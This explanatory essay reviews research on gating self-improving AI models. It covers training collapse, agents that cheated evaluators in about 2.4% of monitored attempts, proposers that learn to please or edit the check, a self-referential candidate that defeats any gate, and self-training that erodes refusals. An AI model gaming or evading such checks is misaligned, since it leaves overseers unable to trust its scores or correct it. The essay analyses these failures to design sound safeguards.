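In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Jianzhe Lin (2026) used REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning, to train two Qwen2.5 models (three and seven billion weights) on competitive programming problems. Each model wrote 16 programs per problem, a grader ran them on test cases, and each program that passed every test earned a reward of 1.

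In one 200-step run, the larger model's score rose from 25% to 81% within about 50 steps and then fell almost to zero. The main experiment had ten rounds of 20 steps, each round starting from the previous round's weights. Within a round, the larger model's score peaked at 34.3% on average and ended at 16.6%. About 78% of the fall typically happened in a single step near the end of the round. In a single round with another model, Gemma 3 4B, the score rose from 0% to 32.8% and fell back to 0%.

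The type of problem stayed the same, so a switch to a new task can't explain the fall. Lin suggests that early training strengthens useful habits the model already has, and that further training narrows it to a few brittle patterns that happened to earn rewards. But the experiments don't test this explanation, because they tracked only the share of correct programs, not how varied the programs were. Penalizing the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour didn't help. With two versions of the penalty, every 50-step round ended with a score of 10% or less.

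### How much of the collapse is real?

According to the paper's appendix, the score at each step comes from 16 programs for one randomly chosen problem. This is a serious weakness, since the score can fall just because the next problem is harder.

Suppose a model never changes, always solves one problem in five, and never solves the others. Over 20 steps, it has a 99% chance of scoring 100% at least once and an 80% chance of scoring 0% on the last step. Its record would look like a rise followed by a sudden collapse.

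Some of Lin's other results suggest that this effect is large. In the experiment with penalties, one version ended its first round at 7% and began the second at 56%, apparently with the same weights. In another test, Lin took three saved versions from the 200-step run and trained each for 20 more steps:

| Starting point | Last score | Average over the 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Step 50, at the peak | 81% | 27% |
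| Step 100, during the decline | 77% | 31% |
| Step 150, after the collapse | 0% | 24% |

Lin emphasizes the contrast between 81% and 0%. The averages use far more data, and they hardly differ.

Two evaluations, which used different problems, also gave conflicting evidence about whether five rounds of training harmed the larger model. In one, its accuracy fell from 25.0% before training to 12.3%. In the other, it scored 41.5%, compared with 34.2% for an untrained model with 32 billion weights.

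Tests that used the same problems every time give better evidence that self-training can improve a model and then harm it. On one such test, Zhang's model improved after one round of training on its own unfiltered solutions but ended well below its starting accuracy. The reinforcement learning runs by Xu and colleagues that ended in endless repetition failed more suddenly. So the pattern is real, but Lin's figures don't reliably show how large or abrupt the decline is.

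*Model collapse* is a related decline that happens when each model trains only on text from the previous one, so that successive models gradually lose the rarer patterns of human writing. Research has found that keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents it.

### A gate that limits the risk to each ability

Lin also designed a *transfer gate*, which decides whether to reuse a training strategy that worked before. The gate keeps a record of how each strategy changed several abilities. It then chooses among four actions: reuse the strategy, adapt it, try it on a small scale, or reject it. For an action a in situation x, the rule is

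maximize E[Δ_target | a, x], subject to P(Δⱼ < −ε | a, x) ≤ α for every protected ability j.

Here Δ_target is the change in the ability the training is meant to improve, and Δⱼ is the change in protected ability j. The gate picks the action with the largest expected gain, provided that each protected ability has at most a probability α of falling by more than ε.

Suppose ε is 3 points and α is 10%. Past results suggest that a strategy will lower the model's skill in another programming language by 1 point, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A 3-point loss is one standard deviation worse than expected, so under a normal distribution the chance of a larger loss is 16%. This is above α, so the gate rejects the strategy. If more data reduces the standard deviation to 1 point, the chance falls to 2% and the strategy passes.

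The strategy still loses 1 point on average each time, so using it repeatedly could cause the slow decline that Feng and colleagues call bio-creep. The limit α also applies to each ability separately, so with ten protected abilities and a 5% risk for each, the chance that a single update badly damages at least one could be as high as 50%.

Lin did not test this gate. The experiments used a simpler rule that looked only at the programming score. It started the next round from the version with the highest score, and if the score had fallen too far by the end of a round, it shortened the next round or rejected the strategy. Lin compared this with an early-stopping rule, which also continued from the highest-scoring version but set the length of the next round to three steps more than the last round had needed to reach its peak. These are the average scores at the end of ten rounds:

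| Training | 3 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| REINFORCE with the simplified gate | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 8.2% | 22.2% |
| GRPO | 6.8% | 20.7% |
| GRPO with the simplified gate | 4.7% | 20.4% |
| GRPO with early stopping | not tested | 17.0% |

Neither rule clearly beat the other. The simplified gate finished 1.3 points ahead with the smaller model, which is too little to mean much over five runs. Early stopping finished 8.4 points ahead with the larger model, but it had only three runs and the margins of error overlap. Early stopping took about 22 hours of GPU time instead of 42. It didn't prevent every failure. One of the three runs that combined it with GRPO fell from over 30% in the ninth round to 0% in the tenth.

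Both rules also choose a version by its score on one random problem, so they may often pick the step with the easiest problem instead of the best model. Lin reports that the larger model scored 25.0% before any training, which is higher than all of these averages. A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by saving the model every few steps and testing each saved version on the same few hundred problems.

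### A proposer that learns to please the check

A higher score is also misleading if the proposer raises it without improving the model. Training the proposer on its scores reinforces such shortcuts, but a capable model may use them even without that training.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) looked for such behaviour. In the main experiment, agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods for smaller models. Each agent tried to reduce one of ten faults, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and a separate evaluator scored the result. A monitor then reviewed 1,601 attempts and identified cheating in 39 (2.4%). The researchers reported the best method for each fault, and none came from those 39 attempts.

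If each proposal had an independent 2.4% chance of including an attempt to cheat, a series of forty would include at least one attempt about 62% of the time. The true rate could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 judged the suspicious cases and may have the same blind spots as the agents. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, since this model's attempts still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may be harder to monitor.

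The experiment also didn't train the agents on their scores. They could learn from notes and one another's results, but their weights stayed the same, so the 2.4% doesn't show how often a proposer would cheat after many rounds of training to pass a gate.

### Making the check harder to game

Chen and colleagues kept the scoring out of the agents' control. An agent submitted a trained model to the evaluator and never saw the test examples. A monitor had to approve the code before each training run, and any later change required new approval. The operating system blocked access to the held-out data, so this protection didn't depend on the agents following an instruction.

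They also made it hard to succeed on one test at the expense of others. For each of the three to five tests of a fault, they calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

They then combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares and takes the nth root. If a method achieves 60% of the possible improvement on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero. Using several tests seems to have mattered, because when agents optimized for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

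For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues used this test to choose methods for further study, so for the final assessment they used Petri, a separate tool in which a language model invents new conversations meant to provoke the fault. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison.

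Even a held-out test loses its value with repeated use, so a system that runs for hundreds of rounds needs a supply of new problems, ideally from people or models that have no part in writing the updates.

### What checking the gate's logic can prove

A proposer that can edit the gate doesn't need to trick it. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, describes software for running AI agents with a gate that follows five rules:

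1. The gate accepts a change only if it brings a verified gain and survives a test with deliberate attacks. A tie is not enough.
2. The proposer can't edit the rules for acceptance.
3. The system can undo any accepted change in one step.
4. The gate can't accept a change if all of its tests are out of date.
5. The decision depends on externally verified answers, not on how confident the model says it is.

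A program checked these rules on all 72 possible inputs to a simplified model of the gate. In a smaller example, the gate considers whether the score rose, stayed the same or fell, whether the candidate passed the attack test, and whether the tests are fresh. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, and the gate should accept only one of them. A program can try all twelve and report any mistake.

A faulty checking program could approve every gate, so Soni also gave it five deliberately broken versions of the gate, one for each rule, and it caught all five. This precaution is useful for any safety check.

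In an experiment with a small language model, the gate accepted a strategy the system proposed, and accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20% to 70%. The gate also rejected one candidate that only made the model more confident and another that lowered accuracy. Soni doesn't name the model, give the number of test problems, or describe the accepted strategy as a change to the weights. The experiment shows that the gate can make sensible decisions, but not that it would stay reliable over a long series of weight updates.

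The check of the 72 inputs confirms that the gate responds correctly to them, but it assumes that inputs such as "verified gain" are true. A flawless gate would therefore still accept the edit that only makes the model answer yes to more of the pump questions, or one whose gain came from a few lucky answers. The gate can also make the wrong decision when a new test's questions are almost the same as the old one's.

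The simplified model could also differ from the software that runs. Soni acknowledges that the exhaustive check covers only a small model of the gate's logic, not the learned parts of the system, and that all the results come from Soni's own tests. Outside reviewers would therefore need to examine the test questions, the grading and the running code as well as the rules.

### Safety behaviour that the score ignores

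A gate can also work correctly while the model becomes less safe, because the score doesn't measure safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested models before and after training on tasks the models had generated themselves. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model writes coding problems and then solves them. In another, AgentGen, a model creates planning tasks for an agent. Every model trained with these methods became less safe on tests with harmful requests or risky situations.

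Shao and colleagues trained two models with seven billion weights for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. The share of safe responses to harmful requests gradually trended downward.

A third method, SEAgent, trains a model to operate a computer and concentrates on tasks that the model recently failed. After training, the model carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing websites.

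Shao and colleagues found that safety declined even when the training material the model generated contained nothing explicitly unsafe. One likely reason is the overlap in weights that also causes forgetting. But the Absolute-Zero models started from versions without the usual training to follow instructions or refuse harmful ones, so some of their decline may mean only that they became better at doing what anyone asked. That explanation fits AgentGen less well, because its starting model had already had that training.

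The size of the loss probably depends on the method. Xu and colleagues found no clear change in refusals after three rounds of self-training on maths. An earlier ten-prompt test had shown a false 10-point drop, so they replaced it. Shao and colleagues also measured refusals, along with harmful actions, but they did not measure honesty. A model could keep refusing dangerous requests while becoming more willing to invent facts or hide its mistakes.

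Repairing the damage afterwards may be difficult. Shao and colleagues gave one Absolute-Zero model extra safety training, which raised its share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75% but did not restore the original level. On a test with 400 requests, that gain would be 13 responses, so part of it could be chance. Chen and colleagues tested methods that reduced faults much more, but they didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A self-editing model would continue such training after every repair.

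### Tests that protect safety

A gate can reduce this risk with *protected tests*, which a candidate must pass however much it improves on its main task. These tests might cover harmful requests, honesty and safe tool use. As with accuracy, the gate should compare each candidate with both the original model and the incumbent. The protected scores shouldn't count toward the proposer's reward, or the proposer could learn to do well on those particular tests.

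A protected test that is too small can miss large drops in performance. Chen and colleagues used three protected tests of general abilities and rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. One test measured whether the model followed 200 sets of precise instructions. At an accuracy of about 70%, each interval extends 6.4 points in either direction, so accuracy on this test would have to fall by nearly 13 points before they rejected a method.

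All ten selected methods lowered the score on this test, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, but all ten passed the gate because no single drop was large enough to trigger it. If the training had no effect, the chance of ten declines would be about 1 in 1,000, the same as ten heads in a row. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because several methods started from the same model and share a baseline, but the losses were probably real. Anthropic's summary of the experiment therefore goes too far in describing the improvements as coming without a loss of capabilities.

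The same arithmetic applies to a safety test. Suppose a developer wants to rule out a drop of more than 2 percentage points in the refusal rate, and an update changes 4% of the responses, half of them for the better. By a standard approximation, a paired test at the 5% level needs about 620 prompts to have an 80% chance of ruling out a drop that large. The gate should reject the update if the test can't rule it out. Chen and colleagues' gate instead accepted a method unless the test clearly showed a loss.

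Rare failures are harder to find. If a model passes 300 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Tests also can't find types of failure that nobody thought to include. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had no warning of such severe misbehaviour from its pre-release audits. It then added tests for that behaviour, including a security exercise with no permitted solution. The models involved didn't edit their own weights, but a self-editing system faces the same problem and creates new versions much faster.

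The tests should also cover any notes or memories the model uses. Shao and colleagues gave an agent summaries of what it had learned from earlier programming work. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although its weights hadn't changed. If a self-editing model uses a record of past sessions, a gate that tests only the new weights could miss a similar drop in refusals.

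### Undoing updates and asking a person

*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version after an accepted update turns out to be harmful. Soni's one-step rule covers problems that someone notices immediately. Drift may become clear only after thirty updates, so a system should keep every accepted version, or at least the original weights and each update in order. This takes little storage with LoRA.

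Going back thirty versions also removes the useful updates made since then. Subtracting only the harmful update may not work, because the proposer wrote the later edits for weights that already included it. A safer procedure is to return to the last good version and put the later edits through the gate again. The system should also restore the notes and training examples from that time, or the restored model may learn the same harmful behaviour from material the faulty version left behind. Rollback can't reverse anything the faulty model did for its users.

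Human approval can cover decisions that are too risky to automate. One part of Soni's system proposes changes to the system's own safety rules. It can make a rule stricter without human approval if the change passes all the tests, but a person must approve any change that loosens a rule. In a demonstration, it lowered the risk level that triggers a warning from 0.80 to 0.59 on its own, so it would issue warnings sooner. The system also drops any proposal whose effects it did not predict correctly.

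This rule is harder to apply to weights, because nobody can tell from a million changed weights whether a model has become more cautious, whereas a program can check that a threshold of 0.59 is stricter than 0.80. Greater caution also isn't always better, since a model that refuses every request would pass many safety tests. So in experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests.

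A person approving weight updates would have to rely on test results and examples of changed behaviour. No one can realistically study hundreds of updates in detail, so a system could require approval only when a protected score falls, a test result is unclear, or somebody wants to change the gate. Chen and colleagues made such reviews easier by having each agent describe its method before seeing any results. The agent couldn't revise the description to fit the results, and a second monitor compared it with the code.

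There is little evidence about how well people would make these decisions. Soni's demonstration used a stricter rule that needed no approval, and Chen and colleagues didn't measure whether reading the descriptions helped people identify harmful methods. A reviewer who sees only a higher score and a list of passed tests has the same information as an automatic gate and will probably make the same mistakes.

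## Can an automatic check guarantee that every kept update is an improvement?

A check that relies on tests can miss any harm the tests don't measure. The Gödel machine, described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), instead requires a proof that a rewrite is useful. With such a proof, it can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs.

### What a Gödel machine must prove

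The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher generates possible rewrites and, for each one, looks for a proof that

expected utility of making the rewrite now > expected utility of keeping the current program.

Utility usually means the total reward the machine will collect over the rest of its lifetime. When the searcher finds a proof, the machine makes the rewrite.

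If the machine keeps its current program, it also keeps searching for rewrites. Suppose one rewrite would raise the expected total from 100 to 110, but the searcher would soon find another that raises it to 130. Waiting is better, so as long as its axioms are sound, the machine can't prove the inequality and doesn't adopt the first rewrite. The proof also has to account for the new program's later rewrites of itself, because they affect its expected reward.

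The searcher reasons from axioms, which must describe:

- how each instruction changes the computer's memory
- which events bring rewards, and what each computation costs
- how the environment may respond to the machine's actions
- the rules of arithmetic and probability
- the initial program and the contents of memory
- the utility function.

For a language model, the environment is the hardest item on this list. Suppose a self-edit changes the model's answers about the pump. A proof that the edit is an improvement would need axioms describing which questions people will ask and which answers are right. Running both models on a fixed list of 200 questions with an answer key shows which one scores higher, and the Gödel machine accepts the observed result of a computation as a theorem, but that theorem covers only those 200 questions. Nobody has axioms for everything users might ask, or a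 general way to work out a trained network's accuracy from its weights without running it.

Some changes are much easier to justify than others, such as Schmidhuber's example of making a subroutine twice as fast. The machine can prove that this is worth the short time the change takes without calculating the exact utility of either choice. A self-edit is harder to justify because it is meant to change the model's answers rather than produce the same ones faster. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove from its axioms with the time and memory it has.

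### A candidate that defeats any gate

A gate is *sound* if it accepts only real improvements and *complete* if it accepts every real improvement. Each property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Moser and colleagues prove that no program that always reaches a decision can be both sound and complete for all possible updates.

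Their proof treats agents as programs and uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0. It scores 0 if it outputs anything else or never stops. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Assume that a sound and complete gate exists.
2. Let the incumbent be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0.
3. Write a candidate that runs the gate to find out whether the gate would accept it as a replacement for the incumbent. If so, the candidate outputs 0. If not, it outputs 1.
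4. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate scores 0 and is no improvement, so the gate isn't sound.
5. If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate scores 1 and is a real improvement, so the gate isn't complete.

The gate always either accepts or rejects, so the assumption in step 1 must be false. Step 3 needs a program that can refer to its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, guarantees that such a program exists.

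The outputs 0 and 1 are only the simplest choice. The candidate could instead act like a bad agent when the gate accepts it and like a good one when the gate rejects it. The proof requires only that the score depend on a program's behaviour, not its code, and that one achievable behaviour score higher than another.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem from 1953, which shows that no program can decide any nontrivial property of what other programs compute. They also prove that no gate can always pick an improvement from a list of proposals that contains one, a task easier than judging every candidate. Any such gate fails on a list whose first candidate outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise, and whose other candidates are copies of the incumbent. If the gate picks the first candidate, it has picked a program that scores 0, and if it picks a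 copy or nothing, it has missed a real improvement.

### Randomness and secrecy

Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help, even if the gate may be wrong up to a third of the time. As long as the gate always stops, another program can run it on every possible sequence of coin tosses and accept if the gate accepts in a majority of them. With three tosses, for example, there are eight sequences, so the program accepts if the gate accepts in six of them. This program would be a sound and complete gate without any randomness, which the proof has already ruled out.

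Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for a proposer to write the candidate that the gate misjudges, but that candidate still exists, so the gate can't be right about every possible update. Hiding the code also becomes less effective over time, because a proposer can learn from which edits pass, as in Zhang and Li's system. The construction fails if the system generates candidates without any information about the gate, but then the proposer can't learn from its rejected edits either.

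The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that includes human review, because the proof covers only decisions made entirely by a program. Human review could therefore help, but the theorem doesn't show that a reviewer would make the right decision.

### Why a proof-checking gate misses improvements

A gate that accepts a candidate only with a valid proof of improvement is sound if its axioms are true. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate can't also be complete.

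The difficulty comes from programs that never stop. Such a program scores 0 under the simple score above, so a program that outputs 1 is an improvement on it. But running a program for a million steps doesn't show that it will never stop, and some programs run forever even though this can't be proved from the gate's axioms.

The gate must miss infinitely many true improvements. A computer can list every improvement the gate could accept by listing all valid proofs one after another, but no computer can list all true improvements and nothing else. If the gate missed only finitely many, a programmer could add those to the list by hand and complete it.

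### What a limited test can guarantee

The guarantees hold again if the gate sets three limits in advance: how long each candidate may run, how many proposals it will test, and how long the proposer may take to produce each one. The gate can then run every candidate up to the time limit and pick the first that scores higher than the incumbent. This procedure always finishes, never picks a candidate without a higher score, and finds a higher-scoring candidate if the proposals include one.

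The self-referential candidate no longer works because the gate takes longer to run than any candidate is allowed. A candidate that runs the gate inside itself times out before answering and scores 0.

Most gates for language models already have such limits, with a fixed set of problems, a maximum answer length and a small number of candidates. But the guarantee applies only to the score under those limits, and only if the gate can calculate that score exactly. It doesn't remove the sampling noise from randomly generated answers.

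Moser and colleagues extend the result to agents that interact with an environment, as long as the environment has a finite number of possible responses whose probabilities a computer can calculate. Even then, an exact check can be impractical. If the environment can respond in ten ways at each of 20 steps, there are up to 10²⁰ histories to examine.

### Five accepted updates that make a model worse

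Limits on the test create a different problem over a series of updates. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the gate counts an answer only if it arrives within the time limit. The original program solves all ten, but too slowly to get credit for any of them. Each update makes one slow answer fast and breaks another:

| Updates accepted | Fast and right | Slow but right | Wrong | Timed score | True score |
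|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The timed score rises with each update, from 0 to 5, so the gate accepts all five, even though the true score falls from 10 to 5. None of the updates refers to the gate or is designed to trick it. Comparing every candidate with all earlier versions prevented bio-creep in the simulations by Feng and colleagues, but it doesn't help here because each version has the best timed score so far.

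Something similar could happen to a language model if a gate with a low token limit rewards short answers. A low limit probably also explains why Fan and colleagues' check ranked two edits in the wrong order, although both edits still helped at the higher limit.

Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the quick test for each update and occasionally running a second test with a much higher limit. In the example, running the second test after the third update would show that the true score had fallen from 10 to 7. The second test should compare the current model with the original, because a comparison with the previous version would show only the latest one-point loss.

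The longer test also has a time limit, and the same construction works for any limit, so updates could damage answers that are too slow even for the longer test. A proposer might also learn when the longer tests take place, and Moser and colleagues do not determine how much damage could build up between tests.

### How much of this applies to a LoRA update?

These worst-case results show that no gate can be right about every possible program, but a particular gate may still be wrong only rarely. Moser and colleagues say that useful gates and real self-improvement remain possible.

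The proof also allows a candidate to be any program, while a LoRA update changes only the numbers in a fixed network. The network does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, so it always stops if answer length is limited. In principle, a computer could then test it on every possible prompt up to a given length. But with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, and nobody has an answer key for them. For a LoRA update, these two practical problems are bigger obstacles than the logical paradox, which matters more for an agent that can write and run code without a time limit.

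Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can limit the total risk of accepting an unsafe update while continuing to accept useful ones forever. One way to limit the total is to shrink the risk allowed for update n like 1/n², roughly as in Wu and colleagues' error budget. Scrivens proves that if safe and unsafe updates partly look alike to the gate, its chance of accepting a safe update must then shrink so quickly that it accepts only a finite number of them on average. *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026) reports that every gate of this type failed in all 18 experimental configurations. Scrivens's proof probably doesn't rule out Wu and colleagues' approach, because collecting more test data for later updates can make good and bad ones easier to tell apart.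 Restricting the kind of change may also permit a different kind of check.

Scrivens proposes accepting only updates that stay within a proven safe distance of a verified model. Suppose a safety score must stay above 70, the verified model scores 76, and moving the weights by one unit has been proven to change the score by at most 20 points. Any update smaller than 0.3 units is then safe. Scrivens derives such limits for LoRA updates to a common type of language model. They can rule out the kind of harm the score measures, but they don't show that an update is an improvement. In a series of updates, the limit would have to apply to the total distance from the verified model, because many small steps could otherwise leave the safe region.

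### A fixed checker and a changing system

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) studies systems that rewrite themselves while the checker stays the same. Every new version must pass the same admission test, stay within the same limits on size and running time, and submit its answers to the same final check. Lu proves that the tasks solvable by any permitted series of versions then belong to the same complexity class as the tasks a single version can solve, because a solution could include the whole history of changes and the fixed checker could examine that history together with the answer.

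A new version may still solve more tasks than the last one or solve them faster. Lu separates these two effects with a simple repair program that uses no neural network. It had to reconstruct 2,187 small logical programs by choosing the right operations. Feedback about its mistakes cut the average number of checks per solution from 1,094 to about 10, but didn't let it reach any more targets. When the repair program had permission to edit only part of the code, it could reach just 81 targets. In a test with a limited number of attempts, either adding feedback or expanding edit permissions could raise the score.

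The proof doesn't show that a new version is better. It also assumes that the checker never approves a wrong answer from any permitted version, which would be hard to establish for a language model.

For deciding whether to keep a new version, Lu gives a separate rule. The gate tests both versions on m fresh problems and accepts the candidate only if

average gain > τ + b + √(2 ln(1/δ) / m).

Here τ is the gain the developer wants to guarantee, and δ is the acceptable risk of error. The allowance b covers the possibility that the gain is smaller in real use than on the kind of problems in the test.

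With τ = 0, a risk of 2.5% and 2,000 problems, the last term is 6.1 points. If the gain in use could be 3 points lower than in the test, the candidate must gain more than 9.1 points in the test. With 50,000 problems, the requirement falls to 4.2 points. More problems of the same kind don't reduce b, so the requirement can't fall below 3 points.

The developer has to justify the allowance b with evidence from outside the test. Lu gives the extreme example of a test that always reports the largest possible gain when the candidate is as bad as possible. If the developer sets b to zero, more testing only increases confidence in the wrong conclusion. The correct b is so large that the gate would reject every candidate.

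The problems must be fresh even if the proposer never sees them. Suppose the gate secretly picks one of 20 tasks and uses it for every test. Each of 20 candidates can solve only one task, and no two solve the same one. Any particular candidate has a 5% chance of passing, but if the system tries all 20, one is certain to pass. With a new random task for each test, the chance that at least one passes would be 64%. The gate could limit that risk by making each test stricter, but limits based on the 5% figure don't work for the reused task, because each rejection makes the next candidate more likely to pass.

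### A gate with a margin and a capacity limit

A gate can safely reuse a test set if it accounts for every model the system might choose. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, base such a gate on *capacity*, a measure of how many different patterns a family of models can fit.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a program that labels points on a line as positive or negative, using the sign of a polynomial. With enough terms, the polynomial can match any set of labels. A polynomial of degree 19 can fit 20 points perfectly even if their labels were chosen by coin toss, but it will be no better than chance on new points. An agent that keeps adding terms whenever they improve the fit will eventually be able to fit random labels in this way. The researchers call the conflict between improving the measured score and remaining able to learn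 from limited data the *utility-learning tension*.

Their Two-Gate rule accepts an update only if it meets both of these conditions:

- **Margin.** The measured error falls by at least 2ε + τ.
- **Capacity.** The new model belongs to a family that the developer fixed in advance, with a capacity no greater than a limit K.

The number ε is large enough that, with high probability, the measured error of every model in the family is within ε of its true error. Suppose ε is 2 points and τ is 1 point, so a candidate must reduce the measured error by 5 points. At worst, the candidate's true error is 2 points higher than measured and the incumbent's is 2 points lower. That still leaves a true improvement of 1 point. In symbols,

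R(new) ≤ R̂(new) + ε ≤ R̂(old) − ε − τ ≤ R(old) − τ,

where R is the true error and R̂ the measured error.

The number of tests doesn't matter, because ε already covers the whole family. The developer must choose the family, K and the margin before seeing any results from the test set. The rule also means that improvement must eventually stop. If the error starts at 40% and the best model in the family has an error of 25%, the gate can accept at most 15 updates that each reduce the error by at least 1 point.

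The capacity limit has to cover the whole series, so a limit on the rank of each LoRA update isn't enough. Merging never changes the network's design, so the capacity does stay finite, but it may be far too large for a useful guarantee. Leaving out a constant factor,

ε ≈ √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of test problems. Even a small LoRA update can have over 100,000 adjustable numbers. If the capacity were 100,000, keeping ε at 2 points would take about 250 million test problems. Wu and colleagues' gate needs far fewer because it compares two particular models on fresh problems and doesn't have to cover a whole family.

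Wang and colleagues note that modern networks often do much better on new data than such worst-case formulas predict. The Two-Gate rule could therefore reject many useful updates. Like the error budget, it assumes that all problems come from the same distribution.

The guarantee also ends if the system can weaken the gate. A Gödel machine may rewrite its own proof searcher only after proving that the change is useful, including its effect on later rewrites. The Two-Gate rule has no such protection built in. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to the gate to preserve the capacity limit. The last option needs another gate to check those changes, and that gate would also need protection. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem.
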